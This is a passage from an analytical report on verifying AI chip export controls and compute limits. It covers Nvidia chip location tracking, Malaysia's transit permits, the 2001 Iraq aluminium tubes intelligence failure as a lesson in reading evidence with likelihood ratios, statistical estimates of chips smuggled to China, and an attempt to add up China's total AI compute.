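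Operators may also accidentally expose chips in use. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, because the operator had left monitoring software accessible from outside. Nvidia did not deny the finding. However, Tom's Hardware reports that Lava could not tell where the chips physically were. A company's network can extend across borders, so this is weaker evidence of diversion than a serial number from a Chinese data centre.

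Location data also cannot show who is using the chips. If an operator in Malaysia rented its servers to an approved customer one month and an unapproved one the next, the location data would not change.

When Nvidia made its announcement, American law did not require chips to report their location. As introduced, the pending Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have some form of location verification before export, starting within six months of enactment. Fleet Intelligence probably makes such a law easier to pass, because Nvidia can no longer easily argue that location verification is impractical. Nvidia can drop its own policy at any time, whereas a law would bind it and its competitors and could cover every buyer.

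Some buyers would object to being tracked. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and cited American proposals for tracking chips. A data centre owner may fear that a program sending data to an American company could also reveal its business or let someone shut its machines down. Publishing the program's code, as Nvidia has done, helps with the fear of revealing too much, because customers can see what the program collects. Under a compute limit, both sides would have to trust the system, so they might prefer to send the reports to a joint inspectorate instead of the manufacturer.

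### Malaysia's permits

None of these measures shows how many chips lawfully moved on, which is the middle term of the subtraction. A Malaysian rule could provide that number. In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting, transshipping or moving US-made high-performance AI chips through the country needed a permit. They also had to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance if they knew or reasonably suspected that the chips would be misused or used for a restricted activity.

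Honest companies would then have a record of each chip they sent abroad, and inspectors could subtract those chips from the number they expect to find. A company missing 700 chips, with no permits for them, could no longer plausibly claim to have resold them abroad. The rule also gives Malaysia its own offence to prosecute, so it would not have to enforce American law. Advance notice could give investigators time to check a buyer before the chips leave, which they rarely have when servers travel by air.

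Smugglers will not apply for permits, and a customs officer who sees "computer parts" on a declaration may not realise that one was needed, so customs would have to open some of the crates. The permit records also help American inspectors only if Malaysia shares them. The rule came too late for much of the Megaspeed case, because the company had already been importing chips for about two years. For that period, inspectors would have to reconstruct any onward shipments from invoices and customs entries.

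## Inferring a program's purpose from what it buys

Even a complete inventory of the machines in a building may not show what they are for. Analysts easily confuse three questions about purchases: whether the goods arrived, what they are for, and whether the program that would use them exists. Iraq's attempt to buy aluminium tubes in 2001 is the best-documented example of this confusion. American agencies had obtained some of the tubes, but most of them misjudged what the tubes were for, then treated them as the main evidence for a nuclear weapons program that did not exist.

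### The order for 60,000 tubes

In 2000 Iraq's Military Industrialization Commission, which ran the country's arms production, asked a Baghdad trader to obtain 60,000 aluminium tubes. *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright, 2003) uses interviews with the middlemen to reconstruct what happened next. The trader passed the order to a company in Amman, Jordan. An Australian firm, which says it found the request on an aluminium industry website, arranged for a Chinese factory to make the tubes for about $15 each. US intelligence learned in March 2001 that Iraq wanted such tubes, and an Australian defence official asked the firm's head for a sample.

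The first container, with about 2,000 tubes, left Hong Kong in late May. Days later a Chinese official told the factory that the United States was prepared to do whatever was necessary to stop the shipment. The factory stopped making tubes, and the Jordanian government seized the container when it arrived.

The tubes were made of 7075-T6, a very strong aluminium alloy. They were 900 millimetres long and 81 millimetres across, with walls 3.3 millimetres thick and an anodised coating. UN resolutions banned Iraq from importing tubes this strong outside monitored channels, whatever their intended use, so the seizure was justified even if nobody knew what that use was.

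### Rotors or rockets

A centrifuge rotor is also a strong, light tube, and the CIA concluded that Iraq's tubes were most likely rotors. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, CIA analysts thought the alloy, dimensions, cost and tight manufacturing tolerances far exceeded what any non-nuclear use required. They also thought the tubes resembled two early centrifuge designs, the Beams and the Zippe. The US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's specialists on conventional weapons, judged the tubes "highly unlikely" to be for rocket motors, which made the CIA more confident.

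The Energy Department, which employed most of the government's centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were probably for the Nasser 81, an Iraqi artillery rocket. It considered them too narrow and too thick-walled to make good rotors. Its Oak Ridge laboratory found that a centrifuge of that diameter could enrich uranium, but poorly. Iraq had built a prototype before 1991 with four to five times the capacity, so using the tubes for centrifuges would have meant abandoning a better design. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of these centrifuges to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year.

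Albright calculates that 25,000 centrifuges, the number in one official estimate, would also require 50,000 bearings, 25,000 outer casings and 50,000 end caps. Nobody had detected Iraq buying these parts in large numbers, even though it had made little effort to hide the tube order.

The best evidence that the tubes were for rockets was in the IAEA's files. After the 1991 war, Iraq had declared 160,000 tubes of the same alloy, length, diameter and wall thickness for making short-range rockets, and inspectors had seen thousands of them. The Army center's two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the Nasser 81's dimensions. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The WMD Commission found that the CIA refused because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

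The CIA's best argument was about the tolerances, which did seem excessive for a rocket. But they were also odd for a centrifuge, because they were looser than those Iraq had used for its earlier centrifuges, and there was little point in paying for precise walls that would then have to be machined down. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* describes another explanation for the tight tolerances, from the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report, which is that inexperienced engineers may demand high-quality tubes to copy a foreign rocket as exactly as possible. The price was even weaker evidence, since intelligence reports put it at up to $17.50 a tube, while an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 without the tight tolerances.

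A CIA analyst presented the centrifuge case to the IAEA in Vienna in July 2001. Energy Department experts had already told him that his calculation of the rotor's mass left out the end caps and an internal baffle. He added them, then offset the extra mass by reducing the wall thickness from 3.3 millimetres to 1 millimetre. Albright reports that critics began to think the CIA was designing a centrifuge around the tubes. Albright's institute had publicised the experts' dissent before the war, so he was not a neutral source, but the commission, which had access to the classified files, supports his main technical points.

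### The October 2002 estimate

The U.S. Intelligence Community's National Intelligence Estimate *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) included the dispute. In its key judgments, most agencies described Iraq's pursuit of the tubes, along with magnets, balancing machines and machine tools, as "compelling evidence" that it was rebuilding its uranium enrichment program. The Energy Department's dissent on the tubes appeared there as one bracketed sentence.

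In a dissent at the end, the State Department's intelligence bureau judged artillery rockets a far more likely use for the tubes, citing the very large quantity, the way Iraqis had tested them and the lack of secrecy. It also found no compelling case that Iraq had a comprehensive nuclear weapons program, though it believed Saddam Hussein still wanted the bomb and was making at least a limited effort to acquire relevant capabilities.

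The Energy Department was right about the tubes but still wrongly believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. It based this belief on Iraq's other purchases, activity at suspect sites, the regrouping of nuclear staff and reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. The magnets and machine tools among those purchases also had ordinary uses, and the reports of a uranium deal with Niger rested on forged documents. The department's analyst later admitted to the WMD Commission that the department had not wanted to say before the war that Iraq was not rebuilding its program.

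According to Albright, roughly ten agencies each had one vote, and the CIA won a majority. This was a poor way to settle a question about wall thickness, because agencies without centrifuge specialists had as much say as those with them.

### What investigators found after the invasion

On 7 March 2003, shortly before the invasion, IAEA director general Mohamed ElBaradei told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets (PBS 2003). The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country afterwards, concluded that Iraq's effort to make 81-millimetre rockets best explained the order, and found no evidence of a centrifuge designed around such tubes. Iraq already had 500 tons of aluminium shafts 120 millimetres across, a better diameter for a centrifuge, and was using them in its rocket work. The group also judged that Iraq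 had done no work on nuclear weapons design since 1991.

Some details still did not fit the rocket explanation. The rocket program had previously used tubes made to lower standards, and just before the war it was accepting cruder ones made in Iraq. The investigators thought engineers had tightened the specifications partly to satisfy a demanding boss who wanted quick results, which is plausible but hard to prove. According to the Arms Control Association, the group's head, Charles Duelfer, testified that the tubes were solely for conventional rockets, a slightly stronger claim than his group's written finding.

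The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in July 2004 that the information available before the war had indicated a rocket program. According to *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr 2004), the committee also criticised the CIA for claiming that the tubes matched a published centrifuge design from the 1950s, and called the agency's first reports of tests on similar tubes misleading and in some cases incorrect. The WMD Commission agreed in 2005 that an even-handed assessment would have favoured rockets. Neither inquiry found that officials had pressured analysts to change their conclusions, although three Democratic senators disagreed in a separate statement.

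The WMD Commission traced the error to analysts' assumptions. Analysts had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before the 1991 war, and they did not want to be fooled again. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA and the Army center called this a cover story. The commission found that in some offices the centrifuge theory became one that "literally could not be disproved".

### Likelihood ratios

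Probability theory gives a way to measure how much a purchase should change an analyst's mind:

*odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of seeing the evidence if the program exists ÷ chance of seeing it if the program does not exist)*

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the evidence makes no difference, however alarming it looks.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a country has a secret centrifuge program, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25). The analyst then learns of one purchase, which is either strong tubes that would also suit a rocket or thousands of matching parts made to a known centrifuge design. The numbers below are invented.

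| Purchase | Chance of seeing it if there is a program | Chance of seeing it if there is none | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a program afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong tubes | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Matching centrifuge parts | 30% | 0.3% | 100 | 96% |

Buying the tubes raises the odds that a country has a program from 0.25 to 0.375, a probability of 27%. Buying the centrifuge parts raises them to 25, or 96%. The results differ because a country without a program is far more likely to buy the tubes than the parts, while a country with one is equally likely to buy either.

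The American agencies all agreed that the tubes could work in a centrifuge, but that affects only the first percentage, the chance that a centrifuge program would order them. The CIA's mistake was mostly about the second, the chance that a rocket maker would. If an analyst puts the second at 1% instead of 20%, the likelihood ratio is 30 and the probability of a centrifuge program rises to 88%. Learning about the 160,000 rocket tubes should return the second percentage to 20% and bring the probability of a program back down to about 27%, without any new information about centrifuges.

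Missing purchases are also evidence. Suppose investigators would have a 60% chance of noticing orders for bearings and end caps if a program existed, and a 5% chance of seeing something similar if it did not. Finding no such orders then has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.42. Combined with the tube evidence, this lowers the probability of a program to 14%, below the analyst's starting estimate.

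Several ambiguous purchases can add up, but only if they are independent. Three items with a ratio of 1.5 each would raise the 20% to 46%. But if one rocket factory needed all three, the second and third orders would add almost nothing. Iraq's magnets were probably for its missile program, so they did little to confirm that the tubes were for a nuclear program.

The formula also means that no theory can be confirmed by every possible answer. If an Iraqi admission that the tubes were for centrifuges would have made a program more likely, then a claim that they were for rockets had to make it less likely. The decrease could be tiny, since a guilty government would also claim this, but the claim could not make a program more likely.

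The centrifuge parts seized from the ship BBC China on their way to Libya belong in the second row of the table. A single casing might have been mistaken for oil equipment, but the parts came in matching sets, and someone who knew the centrifuge design could examine them.

### What a chip order reveals

Under an export rule, investigators can often ignore what an AI chip is for. If a laboratory in China has a Blackwell chip that needed a licence and nobody obtained one, someone has broken the rule, whether the laboratory uses the chip to train a weapons model or to recommend films. The UN ban on Iraq's tubes also applied regardless of their purpose. Purpose matters somewhat more under the November 2026 remote-access rule, which depends on who uses the chips.

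Under a compute limit, the same chip might be legal. It would count toward a cap on a state's total computing power regardless of its use, so investigators would mainly need to know which state's total to add it to. A limit on large training runs would also require them to find out what the chips were computing.

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company, with every licence it needs, orders 30,000 H100s, roughly enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in a hundred days. The company might plan to rent the chips to one foreign developer for a run that breaks the limit, or to hundreds of customers with ordinary work. Renting to foreigners may be lawful, and companies such as Megaspeed do it openly. The order would be about equally likely under either plan, so on its own it would have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

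The size of each cluster is better evidence of a buyer's purpose than the size of the order. If the buyer divides the chips among 15 separate sites, a single large training run becomes much harder, though not impossible. Putting them all in one building makes such a run easier, but operators also build large sites to save money.

Networking equipment helps show what the chips are for, because chips training one model have to combine their results after every step, often within seconds. A chip answering users' questions usually needs to exchange data only with others in the same server or rack. An order for enough switches and optical cables to connect all 30,000 chips at full speed therefore suggests training. But cloud companies may buy such a network just to attract customers, so having one is weaker evidence for a large training run than lacking one would be against it.

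Who rents the cluster is probably the best clue to its purpose. A contract that gives one AI developer the entire cluster for four months fits a large training run much better than a list of 500 small customers does. But the developer might instead be running several smaller jobs or serving its own users. A dishonest developer could also rent through a dozen front companies, so investigators would need to know who owns the tenants.

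Power contracts mostly show whether the chips could run together at one site. The 30,000 H100s would need about 38 megawatts before cooling. If the company has contracted for only 5 megawatts, most of the chips must be switched off or somewhere else. Electricity meter readings could provide weak evidence of purpose, because a long training run draws fairly steady power, while demand from users usually rises and falls during the day. But an operator can even out the load by running other work when user demand is low.

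Suppose investigators put the chance of a forbidden run at 5%, then assign a likelihood ratio of 2 to the single large cluster, 2 to the network and 5 to the exclusive tenant. Multiplying these ratios raises the probability to about 51%. That is too high, because multiplying assumes the clues are independent, and a tenant who wants to train any large model would ask for both the cluster and the network. The result might justify an inspection but not an accusation.

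Chips are also far easier to repurpose than tubes. A tube cut into a rotor can no longer be used for a rocket, but a cluster can train a model one month and answer customers' questions the next. The Malaysian company could order 30,000 chips in good faith for small customers, then lease them all to one developer a year later without buying anything new.

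## Estimating how many chips were diverted

Many diverted chips have probably gone unnoticed, so the confirmed cases give only a low minimum for the total. Alan Hsu's plea deal covers 1,776 H100s that apparently reached China. Epoch AI, a research organisation, built a database of public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It estimates the true total through 2025 at 660,000.

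Epoch's 282,000 is a much less secure minimum than Hsu's 1,776, because it includes allegations that may prove false. Two disputed cases make up nearly 90% of it: Super Micro, at 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed, at 111,000. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia's auditors could not find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips in late 2025. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If all of Megaspeed's chips are accounted for, Epoch's total falls to about 171,000. Epoch calls its total "neither a ceiling nor a floor".

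Some of the smaller entries are doubtful too. Epoch counts 15,600 H100s for the Singapore server case, apparently by dividing $390 million of alleged sales by $25,000 a chip. But some of those servers may not have held Nvidia chips.

Other alleged schemes moved no chips, and Epoch leaves out attempts that are known to have failed. Gerut (2026) reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that US authorities allege three business partners ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, 600 of them with restricted chips. A company's compliance controls stopped the purchase, and an attempt to buy another 500 servers also failed.

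Known cases also lag behind actual diversion. David Rybicki, a lawyer who works on export enforcement, told Fortune that most investigations take years to develop. Indictments over chips diverted in 2025 may still be appearing at the end of the decade.

### Dividing by the chance of detection

The simplest way to get from known cases to a total needs one more number, the chance p that investigators detect any given shipment. If they have detected n shipments:

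*estimated total = n ÷ p*

Suppose investigators have detected 40 diverted shipments. If they catch half of all such shipments, there were about 80. If they catch 20%, there were about 200, and if they catch 5%, about 800. Chance adds some error even when the detection rate p is known exactly. At 20%, the 95% range around the estimate of 200 is about 145 to 255. That error is small compared with the gap between 80 and 800. Nobody can measure p directly without already knowing the total.

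Analysts also have to decide whether p is a share of shipments or of chips. Suppose investigators find two shipments of 10,000 chips and 20 shipments of 100. If they had a 50% chance of catching a large shipment and a 5% chance of catching a small one, there were probably about four large shipments and 400 small ones, containing 80,000 chips in total. Investigators would then have caught about 5.4% of the shipments but 28% of the chips. Dividing the 22,000 detected chips by 5.4% would give about 400,000 chips, five times the estimate of 80,000.

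### Counting the sellers

The first serious estimates came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and started from the Chinese market. In October 2023, its best guess was that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, or plausibly the low thousands (CNAS, 2023). Less than two years later, Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

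The Wall Street Journal had found around 70 Chinese sellers openly advertising restricted chips and verified 25. Grunewald and Fist allowed for 38 to 150 sellers, each selling an average of 17 to 1,000 chips a month. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the total, producing a range of estimates.

The middle of the first range is about 75 sellers, and the middle of the second is about 1,560 chips a year per seller (both are geometric means). Multiplying them gives about 118,000 chips, fairly close to the published median. But Grunewald and Fist report that news stories imply average sales of only about 200 chips a year per seller. At that rate, 75 sellers would have sold 15,000 chips. They assumed much higher sales because reporters had found single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. That assumption is reasonable,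 but it makes the estimate depend on how common such deals are, and they acknowledge that reporters are more likely to hear about large ones.

Their model also included a second route, in which one to ten cloud companies in Asia act as fronts, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99% of them. They gave only a 20% chance that smugglers were using both routes in 2024, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong. The two largest allegations since then, involving Super Micro and Megaspeed, look more like this second route, though much of the alleged diversion happened in 2025.

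As a cross-check, the two researchers searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. The listings that stated their stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. If the rest had similar stock, all 132 listings would total roughly 100,000 chips. The researchers call this data patchy and likely unreliable, since some listings may be fake. The total also measures stock on one date, so there is no reason to expect it to match a year's sales.

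### A billion dollars in three months

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had entered China in three months. *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (Singh, 2025), a Reuters report, says the newspaper based this on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. Reuters could not verify the figure. *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) describes the total as an estimate from contracts the Financial Times had reviewed. Contracts are good evidence that chips were sold, but weaker evidence that they were delivered.

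Epoch converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents, assuming that 55% were B200s. Multiplying this three-month figure by four would give a poor estimate for the year, because demand for smuggled chips was unusually high in those months. The United States had just restricted the H20, until then the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could legally buy.

### Epoch AI's two estimates

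Epoch's April 2026 study estimates the number of chips smuggled to China in two ways. One estimate covers chips leaving the lawful supply chain, which Epoch calls diversion, and the other covers chips reaching users in China, which it calls resale. Every smuggled chip has to go through both stages, so the two estimates would agree if they were perfect.

The diversion estimate starts with the 282,000 H100-equivalents that were allegedly diverted. Epoch assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers went to China, along with anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It then reduces the total for inaccurate reporting, by about 20% in the median case, and divides by a detection rate with a median of 25%. A rough calculation using the midpoints reduces 282,000 to about 153,000, and dividing by the detection rate raises that to about 610,000. Epoch's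 full simulation has a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. Epoch's main text gives a range of 10 to 80%, although a note gives 10 to 60%. Dividing 153,000 by 80% gives about 190,000, while dividing it by 10% gives 1.5 million. The median is based largely on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), so it relies on analogy rather than measurements of chip smuggling. But Epoch sensibly argues that the rate is higher than for drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often uncover earlier deals.

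To estimate resale, Epoch adapted the CNAS method. It used the same range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024, widened it to 20 to 200 for 2025, and allowed for much larger sellers while the H20 was banned. One reseller, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips in that period. Epoch then added chips that users import without going through the resale market. The median estimate for resale is 700,000, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

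That last adjustment is the weakest part of the resale estimate. Epoch assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through brokers, partly because every known diversion case involved middlemen. But a company that quietly imports chips for its own use would be the hardest kind of smuggler to discover, so the absence of such companies from the known cases is weak evidence that they are rare. If brokers handled only 41%, the resale estimate would double.

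Epoch blends the two estimates instead of adding them, which avoids the most obvious double counting. Five cases appear in both of its lists, but they don't inflate the result. The blend gives more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments include specific quantities. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Averaging also makes the interval narrower than either of the originals, which is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are largely independent. Both estimates use some of the same news reports, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat greater. Even the published interval is too wide to show whether a state that admitted to 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was hiding another million.

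### Reconciling the numbers

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, gives a third estimate of 312,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 and 452,000 in total. The table shows medians and uses Epoch's conversions for the CNAS and Financial Times figures.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 |
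| Financial Times | Three months of 2025 | 24,000 | 44,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch's yearly figures don't quite add up to its total because medians of skewed distributions don't add.

Much of the disagreement concerns which chips people smuggled. An A100 counts as about a third of an H100, and a B200 as about two and a half. Epoch's chip count for 2024 is about 25% higher than the CNAS one, but its figure in H100-equivalents is more than 50% higher because it assumes fewer A100s. ChinaTalk treated the 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100-equivalents. The mix also affects the trend. Epoch estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds from 2024 to 2025, while their total computing power tripled.

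The three estimates provide only limited support for each other because ChinaTalk and Epoch both built on the CNAS model. A single case can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Super Micro indictment.

The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a much larger figure: it believes that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to about 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s by dividing by the rated power of the processors alone. Dividing by the power of whole servers instead, at 10 kilowatts per eight chips, gives about 1.2 million H100s. 1.5 million B200s would be about 3.75 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the top of Epoch's range. SemiAnalysis published its figure in November 2026, so it may include many chips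 that arrived after Epoch's cut-off. But the firm has not disclosed the number of chips or the mix of models, so outsiders can check little of its estimate.

### Comparing two lists

Analysts can sometimes estimate a total without assuming a detection rate, if two independent sources have each found some of the shipments. Biologists use the same method to count fish, by tagging one catch and seeing how many tagged fish turn up in the next. With n1 shipments on the first list, n2 on the second and m on both:

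*N = n1 × n2 ÷ m*

Suppose prosecutors know of 60 shipments and journalists know of 40, with 12 shipments known to both. Prosecutors have therefore found 12 of the journalists' 40, or 30%. If they also found 30% of all shipments, there were 200 in total. The two sources together know of 88 different shipments, so neither would know of the other 112.

The estimate is too low when both sources find the same careless smugglers. For example, smugglers might send 100 careless shipments and 300 careful ones. If each source independently finds 60% of the careless shipments and 10% of the careful ones, each lists 90 shipments. On average, 39 shipments appear on both lists, 36 of them careless. The formula then gives about 208 shipments, roughly half the true total of 400.

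The estimate falls even further below the true total when a network's shipments appear in neither source. If a ministry had moved another 200 shipments through its own staff, with no broker to talk to reporters and no defendant within reach of a US court, neither list would change. The formula would still give 208, even though the true total would be 600.

The estimate can also be too high. Journalists may look for stories that prosecutors have not already told, which reduces the overlap. Analysts may also fail to recognise that two records describe the same shipment. Missing six of the 12 matches in the first example would double the estimate to 400.

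For AI chips, matching cases between lists is probably the biggest obstacle. The Financial Times repeatedly mentioned Super Micro servers in its report on the $1 billion trade, but Epoch could not tell how many of those servers were also in the later indictment. Grunewald describes another case, in which two people who know Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder, told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. It is unclear how many of these were among Megaspeed's purchases. The five cases in both of Epoch's lists don't help either, since each comes from one piece of reporting that covered both ends of the trade.

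### Large buyers and small ones

If a smuggler sends k shipments and investigators have an independent chance p of detecting each one, the chance that they detect none is (1 − p)^k.

| Chance of detecting each shipment | 1 shipment escapes | All 10 escape | All 50 escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 20% | 80% | 11% | About 0.001% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | Almost zero |

Large buyers are easier to catch because they take the same risk many times. At a 5% detection rate, a buyer who sends 100 shipments has only a 0.6% chance of never being caught. If 100 unrelated buyers send one each, investigators will catch about five and may learn nothing about the other 95. A large buyer would still get 19 shipments through, on average, before the first detection.

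A single large order carries fewer risks but attracts more attention. When a broker calling himself William arranged a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s, its size triggered a mandatory Nvidia inspection, according to Epoch. But Grunewald and Fist report that he had rented space in a Malaysian data centre to fool the inspectors, and some weeks later the chips went to China.

The formula can badly overstate the risk to a well-protected network, because its shipments are not independent. Suppose half of all networks have bribed the right auditor and are never caught, while the other half face a 10% risk per shipment. The average risk per shipment is still 5%, but the chance that a random network gets 100 shipments through is now about 50%, not the 0.6% the formula gives. Investigators who have caught only careless networks cannot easily tell whether the risk is split this way or is the same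 for every network.

### Nvidia's half a percent

Nvidia rejects the idea of large-scale diversion. In October 2026 a spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that diversion came to "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases", compared with "the ocean of domestic compute" in China. The spokesperson did not say what total this was a share of, but mentioned tens of millions of GPUs in approved countries. If the total were 20 million, half a percent would be 100,000 chips.

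The half a percent from court cases counts only the diversion that investigators have detected. If they detect a quarter of it, the total is 2%, which is closer to Epoch's median estimate of roughly 3% of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia and Epoch disagree mainly about how much smuggling goes undetected, and Nvidia has published no estimate of that.

Nvidia argues more convincingly that smuggled chips are less useful. It gives smuggled systems no service or support, and told Reuters that building data centres with them is inefficient both technically and financially. ChinaTalk also says it is unclear how well such chips would work in large clusters. These problems may limit demand, but buyers in 2024 do not seem to have found the chips scarce. Grunewald and Fist report that smuggled chips arrived within weeks and cost little more than lawful ones in the United States, which would be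 surprising if very few were getting through. Epoch puts resale prices higher, at up to twice the manufacturer's price.

### How prosecutors and journalists choose cases

Prosecutors prefer cases with documents, an American link and someone they can arrest, and journalists need people who will talk. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, told a US House committee in written testimony that reporters from The Information had interviewed members of eight separate networks in 2024, and that each had provided evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. At William's price of $50,000 a chip, the eight networks' deals would total at least 16,000 chips. But a smuggler looking for customers has reason to exaggerate, and reporters had little reason to write about one who sold only a dozen chips.

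These habits could bias an estimate in either direction. If the known sellers are unusually large, multiplying their sales by the number of sellers overstates the total. If the most disciplined networks never talk and leave no evidence that an American court could obtain, the total is too low. Without a random sample of buyers or data centres, analysts cannot tell which error is larger.

### After lawful sales reopened

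The 2025 estimates may be a poor guide to 2026, because demand for smuggled chips depends on what buyers can get legally. When the United States let H20 sales resume in July 2025, grey-market demand appeared to fall. China then restricted H20 imports, and Epoch could not determine whether smuggling increased again. Arrests in several large cases may also have reduced smuggling.

The reopening of H200 sales had a similarly limited effect. Mahadik reports in *Jensen Huang controversy*, an Indian Express article, that Chinese regulators blocked imports of the chip to protect domestic manufacturers, and that Nvidia's chips seem to have remained in high demand. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s lawfully entered mainland China between December 2025 and November 2026. Those sales probably replaced some smuggling. They also make the resale method harder to use, because a broker offering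 H200s in Shenzhen may now have bought them from someone with a licence.

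## Whether purchases can bound a state's total AI compute

Diverted chips are only part of what a state can use. It may also import chips lawfully, make its own and rent more abroad, so an analyst who wants the total has to add up several terms:

*total compute = lawful imports + diverted chips + domestic production + capacity rented abroad − retired or idle chips*

### The sum for China

In the spring of 2026 ChinaTalk published the most complete public attempt at this sum. The table below uses its figures for three of the terms and Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate for diverted chips. All figures are in H100-equivalents and run to about the end of 2025. The low and high columns are the ends of the published 90% ranges. Nobody has published a figure for retired or idle chips, so that row is assumed to be 10% of the chips inside China in the low case, 5% in the middle case and none in the high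 case.

| Term | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 395,000 | 460,000 | 570,000 |
| Diverted chips | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Domestic production | 560,000 | 904,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 600,000 | 1,026,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Retired or idle (assumed) | −125,000 | −100,000 | 0 |
| Total | 1,720,000 | 2,950,000 | 5,070,000 |

The high total is about three times the low one, and diverted and rented chips account for three-quarters of the gap. Lawful imports contribute little to it because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. Retired chips probably don't matter much either, because the oldest chips in the count, the A100s and A800s, add only about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the total would hardly change if all of them had failed. A limit on chips held would have to count idle chips, since their owner can switch them on again.

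Both extreme totals are unlikely, because every term would have to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a rough 90% range would be 2.3 to 4.2 million. But the terms can overlap. Megaspeed's missing chips belong under diverted chips if they went to China, or under rented capacity if they stayed in Malaysia and Chinese customers use them. An analyst who takes the two terms from different studies may count the same chips twice.

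There are two cross-checks on the total, neither very strong. A second ChinaTalk article estimated the computing power China would need to train and run its AI models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, though it describes this method as the less precise of the two. A reader's comment under the first article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, fairly close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk's figures imply for chips inside China.

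In 2026 China's domestic production of AI chips grew much faster than its lawful imports. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend AI chips that year, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, is aiming for 500,000 chips. Those would add about 130,000 H100-equivalents if they perform like the company's earlier chips. Grunewald estimates lawful H200 imports at only about 40,000, and the newsletter AI Central reports that Nvidia had recorded no revenue from them by April. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that domestic chips will take nearly 90% of China's high-end market this year. There is no comparable estimate yet of chips diverted in 2026.

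*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents for rented capacity as of May. Using the upper figure in the table would raise the high total to more than 12 million, and rented capacity would then account for most of the uncertainty.

### How inputs limit output

China's chip factories don't have to report their output to anyone abroad, but analysts can estimate it from what the factories buy. A chip begins as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. The factory prints many copies of a processor on the wafer and cuts it into separate pieces, called dies. The yield is the share of dies that work. A packaging plant then mounts the working dies next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Most AI chips need both, so the scarcer one limits output:

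*chips = the smaller of (wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)*

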